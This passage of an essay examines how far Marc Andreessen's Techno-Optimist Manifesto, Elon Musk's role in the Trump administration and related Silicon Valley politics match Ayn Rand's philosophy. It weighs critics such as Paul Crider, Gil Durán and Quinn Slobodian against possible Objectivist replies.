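
Rand would have rejected Thiel's account of reason. She held that only individuals can reason, and that reason therefore lets a person stand against the crowd. Jimmy Wales relied on that view when he refused to credit Wikipedia to the wisdom of crowds. Thiel shares this distrust of crowds but bases it on scripture, and Rand rejected revelation as a source of knowledge.

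## Andreessen, Musk and the alliance with government, 2023 to 2026

In 2014 Thiel and Masters told would-be founders that there is no secession from society. In 2024 Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the browser company Netscape and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, helped elect Donald Trump as president. So did Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, and who then joined the administration. Paul Crider complains in The Bulwark's *Elon Musk Thinks He’s an Ayn Rand Hero* that both men keep saying we are living in *Atlas Shrugged*. In the novel, the heroes refuse to serve the government, and most of the business people with friends in Washington are villains.

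### John Galt among the patron saints

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) argues that technology is the only lasting source of economic growth and that everything good follows from growth. He believes that a "demoralization campaign" has been turning people against technology for sixty years, under names such as "sustainability", "tech ethics" and "existential risk".

The manifesto ends with a list of 56 "Patron Saints of Techno-Optimism" in place of notes, and Andreessen promises that anyone who reads their work will become a techno-optimist. John Galt, who gives a three-hour radio speech in *Atlas Shrugged*, is the only fictional character on the list. Rand's own name does not appear.

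Many of the other saints come from the technology libertarianism of the 1990s, including George Gilder, Stewart Brand, Kevin Kelly and Louis Rossetto, a co-founder of Wired. Hayek, Ludwig von Mises, and Milton and David Friedman supply much of the economics. Isabel Paterson and Rose Wilder Lane are closest to Rand, since each published a defence of individualism in 1943, the year of *The Fountainhead*. A few belong to a very different tradition, including Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, who founded Italian Futurism and later supported Mussolini, and the philosopher Nick Land, who wants capitalism and technology to accelerate and has turned against democracy.

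One name among 56 shows that Andreessen admires Galt. His arguments are a better guide to whether he holds Rand's doctrines.

### Two defences of the market

Andreessen describes a sale much as Rand would. A willing buyer meets a willing seller, and "both sides benefit from the exchange or it doesn't happen". He sounds even more like her when he attacks universal basic income, which he thinks would turn people into "zoo animals to be farmed by the state". He says people are meant to be useful, productive and proud, and productiveness and pride are two of Rand's three chief virtues.

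His reasons for favouring markets are mostly different from Rand's. He takes from Hayek the argument that no central planner can know enough, and from David Friedman the argument that people do things for each other only out of love, for money or under force. On this second argument, love does not work on a large scale and force has failed, which leaves money. His "ultimate moral defense" of markets is that they occupy people who would otherwise "raise armies and start religions". Rand would have found this insulting, because she thought producers deserved moral admiration, and this defence presents them as people who might be dangerous without markets to occupy them.

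Andreessen also sees no conflict between profit and a welfare system that protects the vulnerable, because markets create the wealth that pays for it. Rand thought that taxing people for this purpose takes their money without consent, however wealthy they are. Andreessen's view of welfare is therefore closer to that of the founders in Broockman's survey, most of whom wanted light regulation and generous public services, than to Galt's.

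Andreessen and Rand differ most over what justifies a fortune. Andreessen cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the creators of a technology keep only about 2 per cent of the value it produces, and society gets the rest. He concludes that innovation is "inherently philanthropic, by a 50:1 ratio". The two founders with the dental software keep 23 per cent, or $60 of the $260 of value their program creates each month for each clinic. At Nordhaus's rate they would keep $5.20. Andreessen's argument makes the smaller share look far more admirable, but Rand would have defended either.

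Andreessen defends entrepreneurs by pointing to the good they do for others, a standard Rand attacked throughout her career. She agreed that inventors benefit everyone else, and Galt says in his speech that the person at the top of the "intellectual pyramid" gives far more to those below than they give back. But Galt says this to shame people who call the inventor an exploiter. In Rand's view, the inventor would have the same right to his earnings if nobody else gained.

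### Supermen and thinking markets

In the part of the manifesto called "Becoming Technological Supermen", Andreessen wants people to transform themselves "into the kind of people who can advance technology". His methods are technical education, practical skills and working in teams, none of which involves altering the human body. He is closer to transhumanism when he predicts that people will form symbiotic relationships with machines and that AI will expand human abilities "to unimagined heights". He also takes from Ray Kurzweil the idea that each technological advance helps produce the next, so progress speeds up.

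Rand would have enjoyed much of Andreessen's language. He writes that people had a problem of darkness and so invented electric lighting. In Rand's *Anthem*, the hero rediscovers electric light, but the scholars reject it. Andreessen also says that people once cowered before lightning and now "the lightning works for us". Roark, the hero of *The Fountainhead*, called this "the conquest of nature". But Andreessen's own source is Marinetti's Futurist manifesto of 1909, which he paraphrases without naming it, replacing "poetry" with "technology".

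Andreessen departs from Rand on who does the inventing. He calls the market "a form of intelligence" and borrows from Land the idea of a "techno-capital machine", in which the best ideas survive by something like natural selection and combine to produce better ones. In Rand's philosophy only individuals can think. A market lets them trade but does no thinking itself, and progress stops when the thinkers go on strike. Andreessen says his machine has been spiralling upwards for hundreds of years, and if an inventor like John Galt quit, another would presumably take his place.

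Taken literally, Andreessen's argument against slowing AI would make Galt a murderer. Andreessen writes that if people stop an AI from existing, the deaths it could have prevented are "a form of murder", and Galt hid a motor that could have heated hospitals and persuaded doctors to stop work. Andreessen presumably means officials who forbid others to build, and Rand would agree that they use force and the strikers do not. But people die in both cases because they lack the same inventions. To condemn the officials without condemning Galt, Andreessen has to say that the use of force, rather than the number of deaths, makes it murder. He needs Rand's theory of rights to support that, and the manifesto does not contain one.

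### From the manifesto to Mar-a-Lago

Andreessen does not mention Rand when he describes how his politics changed. In *Marc Andreessen on His Intellectual Journey*, he tells Torenberg that a series of events, from Trump's nomination to the Capitol riot of January 2021, convinced him that he understood neither the left nor the right. He decided to read writers from both sides, going as far left as Marx and Lenin. He draws most on Nietzsche, the social critic Eric Hoffer and the political theorist James Burnham.

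He takes from Nietzsche the contrast between master morality, in which strength is good, and slave morality, which sides with the weak. He thinks the West is under pressure to move too far towards slave morality. But he does not want to return to ancient Rome, and suggests a balance between respect for achievement and "fairness and sharing". Rand would have rejected that balance. She would also have rejected the choice between the two moralities, because her heroes want to be neither masters nor slaves.

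Burnham's influence takes Andreessen further from Rand, whose heroes, Galt and his friends, do not want to rule anyone. In his interview, Andreessen says that an established elite protects itself by recruiting talented newcomers. It invites new billionaires to Davos and Aspen, and they soon share its opinions and fund its causes. Anyone who wants to replace this elite must offer a better one, with its own ideas, prestige, money, schools and media. He suggests that such an elite might follow Julius Caesar and rule for the whole country instead of for 51 per cent of it.

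Andreessen's view of charity is also more conventional than Rand's. He and his wife, who has taught philanthropy at Stanford, support a hospital emergency department, where they can sit in the waiting room and see patients being treated. He criticises effective altruists for claiming to calculate the results of their gifts a century ahead. Rand would have objected to the duty to give, which he does not question.

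After the election of November 2024, Andreessen told The Free Press that he had spent about half his time at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club. He also argued that President Biden had tried to kill the technology industry and control AI. Rand's novels allow business people to defend themselves against such threats, and even Hank Rearden keeps a lobbyist. T. J. Rodgers had used the same excuse of self-defense for joining one campaign in the 1990s, but he then kept his company's money away from politicians.

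In *Marc Andreessen Is a Traitor*, Gurri (2025) applies the old objection about public funding to Andreessen himself. Andreessen made his name by co-writing Mosaic, the first web browser to become popular, at a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois. In 1994 the National Science Foundation gave the centre a large grant to continue the work. In private messages that became public in July 2025, Andreessen called Stanford and MIT "mainly political lobbying operations fighting American innovation". Gurri thinks Andreessen betrayed the partnership of government, universities and industry that made him rich.

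An Objectivist could reply that nobody owes an institution loyalty for having spent taxpayers' money. In the same messages, Andreessen complained that immigration and diversity programmes had together shut most children of Trump's voters out of higher education and corporate jobs. This is harder to reconcile with Rand's views, because it treats university places as the property of a group, and Rand, herself an immigrant, thought that only individuals have rights. The complaint also fits badly with what he had told Torenberg, that immigration had enriched his industry and he would not want to live under a system in which it was considered a bad idea.

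### What Musk has said about Rand

Musk has said less about Rand than his reputation suggests. In 2017 he told Vanity Fair that her views were fairly extreme but that she had some good points. The Substack essay *Who is John Galt?* quotes him recommending *Atlas Shrugged* as a "counterpoint to communism", which does not necessarily mean he agrees with it. These remarks are less enthusiastic than anything Wales said about her and most of what Kalanick said.

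His more recent talk of living in *Atlas Shrugged* does not commit him to much either, because anyone who dislikes regulators or taxes can recognise the novel's picture of the country, as Kalanick did.

In the HeraldNet opinion column *Elon Musk could have been a hero in an Ayn Rand novel*, Andreas Kluth finds only "a superficial resemblance" between Rand's characters and people like Musk. One difference is Musk's best-known goal, taking humanity to Mars. Rand's heroine Dagny Taggart runs a railway because she loves running it, and she doesn't claim to be saving the species. Rand would have no complaint if Musk simply loves rockets, but she would object to the effort as altruism if he thinks he owes it to future generations.

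### Crider's case, premise by premise

Crider, an editor of the magazine Liberal Currents, argues that Musk is right to see himself in a Rand novel but wrong about which character he is. Crider knows the novels well, unlike some of Rand's critics. For example, the Substack essay *Atlas Sh\*t the Bed* (Increasingly Radical, November 2026) claims that her ideal society "rewarded the great and punished the lesser of the species". Rand did not want anyone punished for lacking talent. The essay's reading would also let any ruthless rich man pass for one of her heroes, but many of her villains are rich.

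Crider begins with Musk's character. Rand's heroes are arrogant, but they work for themselves and don't care what the public thinks. The one who shows off, Francisco d'Anconia, does it to disguise the fact that he is destroying his own fortune to keep it from the looters. Musk, Crider says, craves attention, bought Twitter partly to be the centre of it, and cheats at video games to look impressive. In Rand's vocabulary, Crider is calling Musk a second-hander. He may be right, but he is judging a stranger's self-esteem from his public behaviour, and Musk could still have earned his money honestly even if he is vain.

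Crider makes a similar charge against Andreessen, who has described a lapsed "deal" between the technology industry and everyone else. Under this deal, founders could get as rich as they liked, and the public would treat them as heroes if they gave money away. He thinks this shows a need for applause. An Objectivist would also object that the deal concedes that an honest fortune needs charity to excuse it.

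The second premise is that Musk is a "looter", Rand's word for people who take what others produce. Crider writes that Musk's companies collect billions in government subsidies and that Tesla stayed solvent only with government help. Mother Jones' *Taxpayer Subsidies Helped Tesla Motors, So Why Does Elon Musk Slam Them?* had already contrasted that help with Musk's criticism of subsidies. Crider quotes Musk's remark, "Take away the subsidies, it will only help Tesla", and calls it a clear admission that he would use state power to cripple his competitors.

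The subsidies count against Musk, but the remark doesn't prove Crider's point. Ending a subsidy takes away nothing that a competitor has earned, and Rand wanted to end all subsidies. Musk's position is still comfortable, because a company that has grown large with public help can do without it more easily than a newcomer can.

Crider's argument is strongest on political influence. Musk spent more than $250 million to help re-elect Trump. According to the biographical article *Elon Musk*, he was a senior adviser to the President from 20 January to 28 May 2025 and led the cost-cutting drive known as DOGE, the Department of Government Efficiency. SpaceX was a major defence contractor throughout that time. Similarly, Thiel had paid for the Senate campaigns of Blake Masters and J. D. Vance, and his company Palantir also sells to the military. Crider calls this the "aristocracy of pull".

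The sum was small for Musk. Forbes put his fortune at about $852 billion in February 2026, and $250 million is 0.03 per cent of that, equivalent to about $300 for someone worth $1 million. Even slightly better government treatment of his companies could repay it many times over. Crider considers it obvious that he gave the money for that purpose. The possible return doesn't prove this, because donors often want the policies they say they want.

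Rand's test is whether business people get through officials what they could not get from willing customers, whatever their motive. By her principles, the army can properly buy a rocket launch it needs, provided that SpaceX wins the contract on merit. Her villain Orren Boyle, by contrast, is a steel company head who uses his connections to get Rearden's metal. But Musk held a post in a government that both paid and regulated his companies. Crider notes that the agencies under attack included the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which directly affected Musk's business interests. Rand might have been glad to see both agencies go, but she would still have objected to an economy in which a manufacturer's prospects depend on access to the President.

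Crider next argues that Musk enjoys destroying things. He cites a 2023 tweet about "a large graveyard filled with my enemies" and the contempt with which Musk closed offices and fired staff. He compares Musk to James Taggart, who boasts of the novel's builders, "Whatever they do, I can undo it." The comparison will persuade only readers who already value the agencies. Rand thought the railway tracks Taggart wants to break were a great achievement, but she did not think that of most federal departments. Crider's evidence of cruelty is more damaging than his evidence of destruction, since Rand's heroes take no pleasure in other people's helplessness, even after they win.

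Finally, Crider calls Musk a white supremacist, citing a straight-armed gesture he made in January 2025 and the racist accounts he has promoted on X. Musk has dismissed the comparison with Hitler. If Crider is right, Musk could not be a follower of Rand, regardless of his views on subsidies. Rand called racism the "lowest, most crudely primitive form of collectivism" because it means judging people by their ancestors instead of by their own minds and actions.

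### What a defender could say

Crider asks whether anyone can imagine Musk, Thiel or Andreessen giving up a fortune for a principle or choosing to endure hardship. Musk meets this test better than Crider expects. He put most of his share of the PayPal sale into SpaceX and Tesla, and both companies nearly failed in 2008. The obvious parallel in Atlas Shrugged is Rearden's ten years of work on his metal. Musk's rockets also fly, which distinguishes him from the novel's villains, whose products tend not to work.

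In "The Question of Scholarships" (1966), Rand argued that opponents of the welfare state may accept government scholarships as restitution for taxes, while its supporters have no right to them. Musk has criticised subsidies, so he might claim this exemption for his companies, but that would stretch her argument a long way. A student gets back some of what the state took from the family, whereas a company that collects billions may receive far more than its owner ever paid in tax, with the excess coming from other taxpayers.

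The best defence of Musk's time in government comes from *Atlas Shrugged*. Near the end of the novel the head of state, Mr Thompson, captures Galt and offers to make him economic dictator. Galt tells him to abolish income tax and then fire his government employees, which horrifies Thompson. Musk spent four months in 2025 trying to fire government employees, and Crider concedes that Rand would probably have favoured abolishing the Department of Education and the foreign aid agency USAID.

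But Galt turns the job down. He makes his demands to show that the offer is a sham, and he will not take power over other people's work even to set them free. He also has nothing to sell to Thompson, while Musk's company did business with the government he was helping to run. Crider adds that Rand believed in constitutional government and did not think that good ends justify any means. An Objectivist who wants to abolish an agency that Congress created by law should want Congress to repeal that law.

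Trump's tariffs are harder still to defend on Rand's terms. If the dental clinic wants to buy a $1,000 scanner from a Canadian firm, a 25 per cent tariff forces it to pay the state $250 for permission to trade, even though neither side has used force or fraud. Otherwise it must buy a scanner it likes less from an American firm that has done nothing to earn the sale. The trader principle rules this out as plainly as it rules out a subsidy. Crider says that many of Rand's devotees, though by no means all, idolise Musk. To be consistent, those who applauded him for cutting agencies would have to oppose the trade policy of the president he helped to elect.

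### Yarvin, Durán and newer ideas

Other critics think Rand is the wrong author to read to understand these men. The journalist Gil Durán, who writes the newsletter The Nerd Reich, has concentrated on the network state, an idea Balaji Srinivasan popularised. Amy Westervelt, introducing an interview with Durán in Literary Hub's *The Real Technofascists of Silicon Valley* (2026), describes the goal, for people who believe democracy has run its course, as "little fiefdoms ruled by tech CEOs".

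Westervelt gives Greenland as an example. Praxis, a company Thiel has backed, hoped to build a lightly regulated city there and tried to buy the island in about 2023. In December 2024 Trump chose Ken Howery, a co-founder of PayPal, as ambassador to Denmark, which controls Greenland's foreign policy. Dryden Brown, the founder of Praxis, shared the news and wrote "According to plan". His post implies that the appointment was part of a plan, but a start-up founder has good reason to exaggerate his influence. Westervelt accepts that Greenland's minerals and strategic position also matter.

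The blogger Curtis Yarvin advocates replacing elected government with a state run like a company, under a single chief executive. Crider writes that Thiel and Andreessen have embraced Yarvin's "racist and monarchical ideas", which Crider considers alien to Rand's thought.

A reader might still move from Rand's view to Yarvin's by asking why someone like Dagny Taggart, who runs a railway so much better than any committee could, should not run the country. Rand would answer that a company has only what people choose to give it, while a state can send the police. She distrusted majorities too, but she wanted a constitution that limits what any government may do, whoever leads it, whereas Yarvin wants a better ruler. Andrew Ryan in *BioShock* is an example of what can happen when people keep admiring a great executive after they stop believing in limits on power.

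The evidence for Yarvin's influence is mixed. Andreessen's list of patron saints includes Galt but not Yarvin, and his manifesto says that technologically strong liberal democracies "safeguard liberty and peace", which conflicts with Yarvin's monarchism. But the list also includes Land, who has written sympathetically about Yarvin's ideas, and Andreessen's remarks to Torenberg about Caesar and a new elite are closer to Yarvin than to Rand. By 2009, Thiel had decided that freedom and democracy were incompatible. Durán's diagnosis therefore fits what these men say about power better than Rand's ideas do, but this doesn't show that they got their views from Yarvin, since Burnham and disappointment with elections could have led them to the same conclusions.

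The historian Quinn Slobodian, who has co-written a book about Musk, also thinks that Rand explains less than she used to. He told Democracy Now! in April 2026 that people had mainly understood Silicon Valley through libertarianism, Rand and dreams of colonising Mars, and that this has been inadequate since at least the release of ChatGPT. In Chicago Booth's *How ‘Muskism’ Is Changing American Capitalism*, he argues that Silicon Valley's billionaires want to make the state a dependent client by taking over functions it can no longer perform, rather than escape from it.

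On Slobodian's account, Washington depends on Musk because his rockets are good, which is almost the reverse of the aristocracy of pull in *Atlas Shrugged*, where Orren Boyle needs political favours because his steel is bad. An Objectivist might see nothing wrong with Musk's position, since a supplier may sell to anyone who wants to buy. But suppose the army could launch its satellites only with one company, and the owner refused a launch because he disapproved of the war. Under the trader principle he may refuse any customer. Yet Rand also held that defence belongs to the state and that the use of force needs a single final authority, and his refusal would give a private seller a veto over that authority. This conflict doesn't arise in the novel, because the honest producers stop selling to the government altogether.
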